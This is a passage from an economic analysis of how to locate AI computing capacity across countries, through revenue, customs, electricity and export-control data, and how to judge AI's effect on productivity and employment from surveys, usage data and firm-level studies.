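Nvidia changed its method in the following quarter and now assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) recalculates earlier years the same way. The table shows the same sales under both methods.

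| Revenue, year to 26 January 2025 ($ billion) | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not shown separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| **Total** | **130.5** | **130.5** |

The new method raises China's figure by 46%, although the chips are in the same places. The change can also mislead anyone comparing annual reports. American revenue in the next financial year was $149.6 billion, which is 144% above the previous year's figure under the old method but 93% above it under the new one.

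Classifying sales by the customer's headquarters gives a better indication of who is buying than classifying them by billing location. But Nvidia uses the headquarters of its direct customers, many of which are Taiwanese companies that build servers for others. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

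The figures can also change sharply from one quarter to the next. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $12.0 billion from customers based in Taiwan in the quarter to 26 April 2026 and $27.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July. Revenue from American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. The likely reason is that American cloud companies bought more of their servers through Taiwanese builders, since Taiwan is unlikely to have more than doubled its own purchases of computing capacity in three months.

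China's figure is just as hard to interpret. In the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) recorded $7.9 billion of revenue from customers based in China or Hong Kong, but shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H200, were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Consumer products are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because Nvidia's worldwide sales of everything other than data-centre products were only $7.2 billion. Some of the remainder was probably equipment that Chinese companies, such as the server maker Lenovo, bought for delivery or resale outside China.

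### What customs data record

Customs data record goods crossing borders, so they track the location of the hardware much more closely. Importers declare a product code, a value, a weight and a country of origin. Statistics offices usually publish monthly totals within about two months.

Nearly every country uses the same first six digits in its product codes, but none of these six-digit codes separates AI hardware from other electronics.

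| Code | AI hardware it covers | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Most AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Some accelerator cards | Graphics cards for games |
| 8473.30 | Circuit boards that carry AI chips | Memory modules and other computer parts |
| 8542.31 | Processors before assembly | Processors for phones and cars |
| 8517.62 | Switches that connect AI servers | Office and home routers |

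Countries can add digits to trade codes to distinguish large servers, but these digits often differ between countries. Import values also depend on prices, so if an AI server costs twice as much as last year's model, the value of server imports doubles even when the number of servers is the same.

To estimate how much capacity stays in a country, an analyst needs quantities:

Chips that stay = chips made there + chips imported − chips exported

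Mexico shows why dollar values are a poor substitute for counting chips. A factory there might import a chip for $40,000 and export it in a $50,000 server. No chip stays, but subtracting exports from imports by value gives −$10,000, as if Mexico had lost computing capacity. Looking only at exports would make Mexico seem like a major source of AI hardware, although the chip came from Asia.

Taiwan has the opposite problem. Its factories make most of the world's leading AI chips, so its exports are very large but almost useless as a measure of the computing capacity in Taiwan. Its companies also sell servers that they assemble abroad. The servers in the first example never pass through Taiwanese customs, although Taiwan's economics ministry could count the sale in its separate survey of export orders.

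### Goods that a company buys and resells abroad

National accounts include some sales of goods that never enter the seller's country. In merchanting, a company buys goods abroad and resells them abroad unchanged, and statisticians record the purchase as a negative export and the sale as a positive one.

Suppose a Dublin subsidiary buys finished servers in Mexico for €50 million in December and sells them to a German data centre for €55 million in January.

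| Irish accounts (€ million) | December quarter | March quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Customs exports | 0 | 0 |
| Exports in the national accounts | −50 | +55 |
| Change in stocks | +50 | −50 |
| **GDP** | **0** | **+5** |

Suppose an Irish subsidiary buys servers in Mexico for €50 million, sells them for €55 million and ships them directly to Germany. Ireland's GDP rises by the €5 million margin, and German customs data show an import from Mexico. If the subsidiary instead shipped the servers through a warehouse near Dublin, Irish customs would record €50 million of imports and €55 million of exports, but Ireland's GDP would still rise by only €5 million. The shipping route can therefore make Ireland look like a large exporter of AI hardware without affecting its output or computing capacity.

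### Ireland's AI exports

AI-related goods made up nearly 13% of Ireland's customs exports of goods in the first part of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Spending on data centre fit-outs fuelling economic growth, claims AIB* (2026). Customs figures do not separate goods made in Ireland from those passing through, but other published totals allow a rough estimate of the split.

The CSO (2026) reported Irish goods exports of €103.6 billion in the first half of the year. At that rate, a 13% share for AI-related goods is about €27 billion a year. ThinkBusiness' *Irish AI trade set to reach €56bn as investment surges* (2026) cites an estimate by the business group Ibec that Ireland's imports and exports of AI-related goods total €56 billion a year. That leaves about €29 billion of imports.

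Ibec also puts Irish investment in computer equipment and software at nearly €6 billion over 12 months. Even if all of that went on imported AI-related goods, about €23 billion of imports would remain. If companies exported those remaining goods, alone or inside other products, the goods would make up about 85% of the value of Ireland's AI exports. The other €4 billion or so would come from work done in Ireland, including any processors from Intel's Leixlip factory that the 13% covers.

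This estimate is uncertain because the two sources may define AI-related goods differently and some imports went to households or into inventories. But imports and exports are similar in size, which suggests that most of the hardware passes through Ireland. The 13% is therefore not a reliable measure of what Irish factories produce.

Net imports are a better sign than gross imports of how much equipment stayed in the country. In June 2026, Ireland imported €1.8 billion of office machines and computers and exported €1.1 billion, according to the CSO. Net imports were €642 million, up from €298 million a year earlier. The increase is consistent with companies equipping data centres, which also raises modified domestic demand, but the category includes laptops and printers, and a single month can be unusual.

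Comparing the value per kilogram of imports and exports could improve the estimate. If a company imports and exports goods with the same product code and nearly the same value per kilogram, it has probably just forwarded them. A large rise in value per kilogram would suggest assembly or other work in Ireland. Statisticians can make this comparison for each company, but outsiders can't because they see only the totals.

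### Electricity, buildings and chip counts

Physical measures avoid most of the problems with invoices because it's hard to run a large data centre without electricity, land and a building. But each measure covers only part of what a government needs to know.

| Measure | Coverage | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | Large data centres in Ireland; few other countries publish it | About half a year after the year ends | Efficiency gains, the split between AI and other work, power generated on site |
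| Grid connections | Sites with a contract for a large supply | None; contracts come years before use | Unused capacity, on-site power, which chips the site will use |
| Construction records | Building projects; the United States publishes monthly spending | One to two months | The chips, and whether the building is full |
| Satellite images | Large purpose-built sites anywhere | Days to months | Chips in rented or older buildings, and who uses them |
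| Chip counts | Most chips from the leading designers, worldwide | About three months | The country, smuggling, retired or idle chips |
| Registers and reporting duties | Operators above a size limit | Up to a year or more | Small sites and false reports; details are often secret |

Ireland's electricity data are unusually good. The Central Statistics Office puts data centres' metered consumption at about 7,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 22% of the national total. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a study for the Irish government, estimates that the country's data centres had 1,543 megawatts of installed IT capacity that year. Running all of it continuously would have used about 13,500 gigawatt-hours. Metered consumption was only about half that, even though it also includes power for cooling.

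Installed capacity measures how much computing equipment data centers could power, while metered electricity measures how much power they used. The two can change separately. A country could double its use of computing without a new building, or open new buildings that stay half empty for years.

Neither figure isolates AI. KPMG lists storage, general computing and specialised processing for AI among the services that data centres provide, and all of them draw power through the same connection. Electricity use also does not directly measure computing, because chips become more efficient. By Nvidia's specifications, its B200 chip has about 2.3 times the peak computing power of an H200 and draws about 1.4 times the electricity. An operator that switched from the H200 to the B200 could raise its peak capacity by about 60% without using more power.

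A register that listed data-centre buildings without their power capacity would badly mislead anyone looking for AI capacity. Ireland had 72 data-centre buildings in 2024, and 40 of them belonged to smaller facilities that together held only 12% of installed capacity. The other 32 were hyperscale buildings, designed for very large workloads, and held the remaining 88%.

Grid connection contracts can show early where computing capacity will grow. KPMG projects that Ireland will add 300 megawatts by 2030, assuming operators sign no new connection contracts. But contracts can be signed years before the machines are installed. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee leases for OpenAI on an Ohio campus with about 4.25 gigawatts of planned IT capacity, nearly three times Ireland's total in 2024. Nvidia does not expect the first of the nine phases until its 2029 financial year, so adding the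 campus to America's capacity today would count machines that do not exist.

Construction spending comes later in the process and is easier to verify. Carpinelli and colleagues use the US Census Bureau's monthly series on private construction, but it covers the buildings and not the servers, which cost much more. They also note that the locations of the big cloud companies' data centres are not fully public. Most estimates put roughly half of global data-centre capacity in the United States.

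Satellite images can fill some of the gaps in data on where computing capacity is located. Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest AI sites partly from the cooling equipment visible on and around the buildings. This method works well for an isolated campus in Ohio but poorly for a few rented floors in Singapore.

Analysts estimate the world's total number of AI chips by dividing chip designers' revenue by chip prices, or by adding up what factories can produce. This total is useful for tracking global AI capacity, but assigning the chips to countries raises the same billing and delivery problems. Smuggling makes it harder still. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. A count based on declared deliveries would have put those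 chips in other countries.

Reporting requirements could show directly where chips and computing capacity are located. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and other details each year. But only totals are public, and operators do not have to list their AI chips.

For most purposes, metered electricity use combined with net imports of servers is the best available guide to where computing capacity is located. If both rise, a country is probably adding capacity. If exports of AI hardware rise while net imports and electricity use stay flat, the goods are probably just passing through the country.

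Remote use of computing capacity is the hardest to measure. Ireland exported €279 billion of computer services in 2024, according to KPMG, but this total also includes software licences and other computer services. Moving a contract to Dublin would raise the total even if the servers stayed in Virginia.

### Rules that depend on location

Compute governance means using control over computing capacity to influence who can build and run advanced AI. The main tools are export controls on chips, reporting requirements for very large training runs, and checks on where chips are. All of these need a definition of location, and the United States now uses several definitions at once.

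| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Location that matters |
|---|---|---|
| US licence based on the buyer's parent | In force since 2023 | Headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent |
| US conditions for selling H200-class chips to China | In force since 15 January 2026 | Delivery to China, after testing in the United States |
| US licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force since 19 November 2026 | Country of delivery |
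| US limit on capacity for restricted users | In force since 19 November 2026 | Headquarters of the companies that could use the data centre |
| US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | Not enforced | Mainly country of delivery |
| EU notification duty for very large models | In force since August 2025 | Where the developer offers the model |
| US Chip Security Act | Bill in Congress | Physical position of the chip |

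None of these rules relies on a billing address alone. The oldest applies to companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed in May that the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. An exporter therefore cannot rely on where the recipient is (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). Sending chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group has needed a licence since 2023.

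That left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips that someone else owned. The November rule requires a licence when a data centre could give substantial computing capacity to companies based in the restricted countries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to check customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" from those countries, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

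The rule caps this capacity at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per data centre, or per group of linked sites, unless BIS approves more. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equals roughly 760 H200s. With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw about 1 megawatt, less than 0.1% of Ireland's installed IT capacity. A breach would almost certainly not show up in national electricity data or satellite images, so enforcement has to depend on operators' records and inspections.

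BIS (2026) requires H200-class chips bound for China to be tested independently in the United States before export. Chips from Asian factories therefore enter the United States, incur a 25% tariff and leave again, so American customs data include imports of AI hardware that no American data centre will use. The amounts are small so far. These sales were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must also give BIS lists of certain remote users, identified by their own location and that of their ultimate parent. These lists would show remote use far better than any published statistic, but only officials see them.

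Thresholds for training runs mostly apply regardless of where the chips are. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the training happens. The American AI Diffusion Rule included export controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. These thresholds identify the developer, which may have rented chips in several countries.

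The Chip Security Act would check the hardware itself. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. In the last of these, a server at a known place contacts the chip and times the reply:

Maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

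Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. That rules out mainland China but not a data centre across the strait in Malaysia. Timing replies is therefore much better for detecting smuggling than for dividing capacity between neighbouring countries, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip.

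The Semiconductor Industry Association says the bill's tracking requirements may be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so an operator with warning could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection follows from the bill's wording. In mid-November, negotiators were still discussing the bill as part of the annual defence act. Its main requirement is that chips carry a security mechanism within a year of enactment.

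For now, checking whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be often requires a visit. EconoTimes reports that US officials opened an investigation in 2024 into possible diversion of chips involving Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, and that agents carried out an on-site check there in June 2025. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue figures are the same whether chips sold to a company like Megaspeed stay in a Singapore data centre or are later moved to China.

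## Choosing indicators of AI's economic effect

Finding the servers does not show whether anyone works differently because of them. An analyst who wants to know that needs other indicators, and two questions help in choosing them:

1. Does the indicator move when only the bookings change?
2. Does it move when AI changes real work and the bookings stay the same?

A good indicator of AI's economic effect should rise when AI raises real output, but not when a multinational merely changes its accounting. Output per hour can fail both tests in an economy that serves as a hub for multinationals, because licence fees paid within a corporate group can raise it without any real gain or hide a gain that did occur.

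| Indicator | Moves when only bookings change? | Moves when AI changes real work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Yes | Partly | Licence fees can send the gain abroad |
| Output per hour | Yes | Partly | Value added can move while hours stay put |
| GNI* | A little | Partly | Includes depreciation on foreign-owned servers |
| NNI | A little | Partly | Leaves out gains that go to foreign owners |
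| MDD | A little | Weakly | Imported servers raise it |
| Corporation tax | Yes | Weakly | Follows booked profit, often of a few companies |
| Services exports | Yes | Weakly | Misses work for local customers |
| Worldwide company accounts | No | Partly | Do not show where the work happens |
| Country-by-country tax reports | Yes | Weakly | Late, and do not separate AI |
| Hours and pay | No | Partly | Move for many other reasons |
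| AI-use surveys | No | Partly | Use is not benefit, and wording changes the answer |
| AI companies' usage data by country | No, if they locate the user | Partly | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Firm-level counts of work done | No | Yes | Do not add up to a national total |
| Electricity | No | Weakly | Shows where computers run, not who gains |

Only firm-level counts pass both tests, but nobody collects them for a whole country. A practical alternative is to read a national figure alongside several others that multinationals' accounting cannot change.

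### Tax, exports and company accounts

Corporation tax receipts are weak evidence of AI's economic effect, even though companies have paid the money, because they depend on booked profit and the tax rate. The same profit yields a fifth more tax at 15% than at 12.5%. A loss-making AI lab may pay almost no corporation tax, however much work its models do.

Multinationals can shift services exports between countries even more easily. In the earlier example of the €100 AI service, the hub gained €100 of exports by taking over €2 of work. Services exports also exclude domestic uses of AI, such as a hospital using it to treat local patients.

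Worldwide company accounts cancel out sales between subsidiaries, so moving a model from California to Dublin does not change a group's reported revenue. This makes them the best check on whether an AI company's sales are really growing. However, they rarely separate AI from other products, and they leave out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. Adding up several companies' revenue can also count the same sale twice. If a cloud company resells a lab's model, both may report the customer's payment as revenue.

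Country-by-country tax reports list a group's revenue, profit, tax and staff in each place. Groups with revenue of at least €750 million file them with tax authorities, and EU law now requires a shorter public version. The profit figures depend on where the group books its profit, but the staff figures are much harder to shift by contract. If a group's profit per employee doubles in Ireland while its worldwide profit is flat, the group has probably moved profit there. Companies have a year after their accounts close to publish, so the reports come too late to explain last quarter's growth.

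### Surveys of AI use

Surveys of AI use pass the first test easily, because a new contract between subsidiaries does not change whether a company's staff use AI. But their results depend heavily on the question asked.

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses such as marketing and finance, which the old question missed.

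Other US estimates for the same months are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the Census figures with separate surveys of workers and executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) recalculated the Census result, weighting each firm by its number of employees.

| US estimate, late 2025 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | St. Louis Fed |
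| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI at work | 41% | Allen |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

Weighting by employment matters because large firms use AI more, and the roughly 95% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees employ only 27% of workers. Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, but the executive survey is another 46 points higher. Most of the gap between the two surveys must therefore come from who answers and what they count as use, though Allen thinks the difference in samples explains a considerable share. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, and that Census respondents may still think the question refers to substantial use.

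Question wording can reverse a comparison between countries. Official statistics cited in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) put AI use among EU firms at 20.0% in 2025, twice the American figure under the old Census question, but surveys of workers rank the United States ahead. The St. Louis Fed notes that the European survey lists eight AI technologies and covers any business purpose, while only about 21% of European firms that use AI use it in production. Applying that share to American data for early 2025 gave a predicted adoption rate of 34% for any purpose. The new Census question found half that rate, so the wording about purpose explains only part of the difference. A list of specific technologies may also remind respondents of uses they would overlook when answering a general question.

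The Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Just before the change, 24.6% of businesses reported using AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, as did about 41% of firms with at least 250 staff. After the change, 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That share was 10–11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

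The bureau also replaced the examples in the question, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with a list that includes marketing, coding and forecasting. Familiar examples could lead more respondents to answer "yes", just as an unfamiliar name leads more to answer "don't know". Analysts should treat October 2026 as a break in the series, as they do November 2025.

Asking firms whether they use AI does not measure its benefit, however well the question is worded. In a Banque de France survey, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more staff used generative AI, and that 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine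 in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Firms also vary greatly in how deeply they use AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) estimates that 21% of the largest listed American companies had AI in production or deeply integrated into their processes in 2025, up from 5% in 2022. By contrast, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI somewhere.

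The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a point a year. They answered before most of 2026's progress in AI agents, so their forecast may be too low. But if it is roughly right, the effect is far smaller than the usual revisions to Irish GDP, so a monitor would not find it in that data.

### Usage data from AI companies

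AI companies can measure use without asking anyone. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calculates an index for Claude, Anthropic's AI model:

Usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Singapore's index was about 4.6, so people there used Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected from its population alone. Chips ordered through Singapore but delivered elsewhere do not affect this figure. The method depends on knowing where users are, so if an AI company classified customers by billing address, its usage data would have the same fault as Nvidia's old revenue figures.

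*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) measures each company's use by counting the output tokens it generates with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, after it adopts the enterprise version. The paper also links some firms to their public accounts, which allows comparisons between heavy and light users.

Token counts measure the length of AI output, so they can be misleading. Korinek and McKelvey found that AI answers have been getting longer, so token counts can rise even if people ask no more questions. An agent that runs all night and fails may use more tokens than a hundred useful answers. Each company also has data only on its own customers, so a country whose firms run open-weight models on their own servers could appear to use little AI.

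### Jobs, hours and young workers

Hours and pay rarely change when multinationals change their accounting, so checks on a hub's growth start with them. But they do respond to interest rates, recessions and changes in what people study, so it is hard to attribute a change in them to AI.

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and split them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

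0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and base pay changed little. It was largest where people use AI to automate tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present this as a causal estimate. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations. EIG (2026), responding to an earlier version, called the AI explanation flawed. Since then the gap has kept widening, long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the case that higher rates caused it but does not rule out other causes.

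In France too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment was not significantly different at firms that used AI intensively. When people stay longer in their jobs, firms need fewer replacements, so a fall in hiring does not necessarily mean that AI has taken over the work. The French finance ministry's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment.

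Studies that find no effect need as much caution. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses in a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 said AI had not changed their total employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) worked out how large an effect could go undetected in such studies. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4–2.2% of their hours, or about 0.36 hours for each hour of use.

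If employers converted all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by roughly 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated a prominent comparison that had found no clear effect, and its margin of error allowed for a fall of up to 0.39%, so the data are compatible with either no job losses or employers turning every saved hour into job cuts. This assumes that time spent with AI is proportional to an occupation's measured exposure, which the available data cannot confirm.

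### Programmers' output

Counting finished work avoids invoices altogether. Programmers are the easiest group to study because their tools record every change they make.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is direct evidence that the work changed. But staff told to double their output may also split their work into smaller pull requests, and a low reversal rate does not show that the extra changes were useful.

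Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked work from coding through to customers' downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build may have held releases back, or people may not have wanted that much more software.

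Suppose software developers account for 4% of a country's value added. If the value of their work rose as fast as coding activity, national output would rise by 7.2%. If it rose only as fast as releases, output would rise by 1.2%, and if it rose only as fast as downloads, the increase in output could be close to zero. The studies do not show which estimate is right, because none of the three counts includes prices.

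Results from a few firms may also overstate AI's effect on the whole economy. Companies that agree to take part in a study may be better at using AI than others. Some of their gains may come from rivals. If an AI-assisted software company wins a contract that another domestic company would have had, that raises its output but not the country's.

### Working through a 15% jump

Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor at a hub's statistics office sees output per hour in information services rise by 15% in a year and has to decide what to report.

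| | Value added (€ billion) | Hours (million) | Output per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three multinational groups | 14.0 → 17.0 | 15.0 → 15.3 | €933 → €1,111 | +19% |
| All other companies | 6.0 → 6.46 | 35.0 → 35.7 | €171 → €181 | +5.6% |
| **Whole sector** | **20.0 → 23.46** | **50.0 → 51.0** | **€400 → €460** | **+15%** |

1. **Check how far the estimate could move.** A 15% rise would survive a revision like the 3-point one to Ireland's information and communication figures for 2025, but the monitor should still mark it as provisional.
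2. **Split the sector.** Three groups account for €3 billion of the €3.46 billion increase, although they provide less than a third of the hours. A rise this concentrated calls for a look at their contracts.
3. **Look for a booking change.** The three groups imported €10 billion of intellectual property the year before, and the royalties they pay abroad have now fallen by €2 billion. With royalties unchanged, the sector's value added would be €21.46 billion and output per hour would have risen by 5.2%.
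4. **Compare the rest with worldwide accounts.** The groups' other €1 billion is about 7% of their earlier value added, and their worldwide revenue rose by 8%. The increase therefore fits ordinary growth in sales, some of it from AI products. It does not show that staff in the hub are more productive.
5. **Estimate what staff could have added.** If the groups pay €80 an hour and AI made their staff 20% more productive, the extra work, valued at their pay, would be worth €240 million. That is 1.2% of the sector's value added, so even a large gain would explain little of the jump.
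6. **Look for AI in the other companies.** Firms that use AI account for 60% of these companies' hours, and their output per hour rose by 6%, against 5% at firms that do not. If AI caused the whole difference, it added 0.6 points to these companies' growth and about 0.2 points to the sector's. The AI users may have been growing faster already.

The monitor can now report that output per hour rose by 15%, or by about 5% excluding the effect of lower royalty payments. The report should add that AI-using companies grew slightly faster than others, but that the cause is not clear from the data. It should not call the jump an AI boom. It also should not conclude that AI had little effect, because the groups' models may be changing work in other countries.

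A flat or falling figure needs the same check. If royalties had risen by €2 billion instead of falling, output per hour would have dropped by 4.6%, even though the same people were doing the same work.

Economic models cannot establish whether AI has raised GDP either. Khabbazan (2026), in *Ireland Selected Issues*, uses an IMF model of the Irish economy that assumes AI productivity gains and calculates their effect on real GDP. Using its results as evidence that AI raised GDP would be circular.

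### What statistical offices can do

An outside analyst could carry out only part of this procedure, because published tables seldom show which companies' royalties fell. The office that collects the data can do much more of it.

Some statistical offices, including those of Ireland and the Netherlands, have units that deal with the largest companies. The same staff handle a group's answers on sales, trade, investment and employment, so they can notice inconsistencies and ask the company about them. For AI, these units should ask each year which subsidiary owns the main models, whether licence fees have changed, and how much compute the group's companies buy from one another. Ideally they learn of a transfer of model ownership before the first GDP estimate. They can explain a jump in GDP and correct errors, but they cannot remove the effect of a properly recorded transfer.

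National statistical offices also need to compare data, because each sees only its own side of a transaction. If the hub records a €2 billion fall in royalties paid to an American parent and American statisticians record no fall in receipts, at least one set of accounts is wrong. EU law allows national offices to exchange confidential company data for statistical purposes, and Eurostat runs an early-warning system for restructurings by multinationals. Ireland has no equivalent general arrangement with the United States, where many of the parent companies are based.

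Statistical offices should also publish results with and without the largest multinationals. Ireland already does this for output, and splitting hours the same way would let readers compare the 15% and the 5.6%. The list of companies should stay fixed for several years, because adding a large company would make both series jump. The results without these companies should only supplement the full results, because they also leave out the real work of the companies' staff.

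The office could improve the evidence on AI itself by linking its AI-use survey to the same companies' hours and value added. That would extend the comparison in step 6 to a representative sample of companies and let the office follow them from before they adopted AI. When the office changes the survey question, it should keep asking part of the sample the old one for a few rounds to measure how much the new wording changes the answers.

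### The confidentiality objection

Companies give statistical offices sensitive data on the understanding that nobody will use it for anything but statistics. A published total can reveal a company's data even when it names no company. If the total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. If it covers three, each can work out the combined figure for the other two. Companies may also fear that data shared abroad will reach tax authorities, and some might answer surveys less carefully as a result.

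This objection is strong against publishing company figures, and the industry tables Ireland republished in July 2026 show how easily a statistical office can reveal too much. It is much weaker against exchanging data between offices, because the law can bind the receiving office to the same secrecy and bar it from passing anything to tax officials.

Offices can also publish more without exposing anyone by combining industries, giving a range, waiting a few years, or asking the companies for permission. The monitor could report that lower royalties explain "more than half" of the jump and leave out the €2 billion. Some of the information is already public, since Microsoft's reports show its Irish profit and staff.

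Publishing a range or combining industries works least well in a small hub where one company dominates an industry. Even a range could reveal details of the company's business, and combining industries could hide the change readers need to know about. The statistical office can instead say that a booking change affected the figure, without giving its size. This still discloses something about the company, but much less than an exact number would, and it would stop readers from treating the whole rise as a productivity gain.
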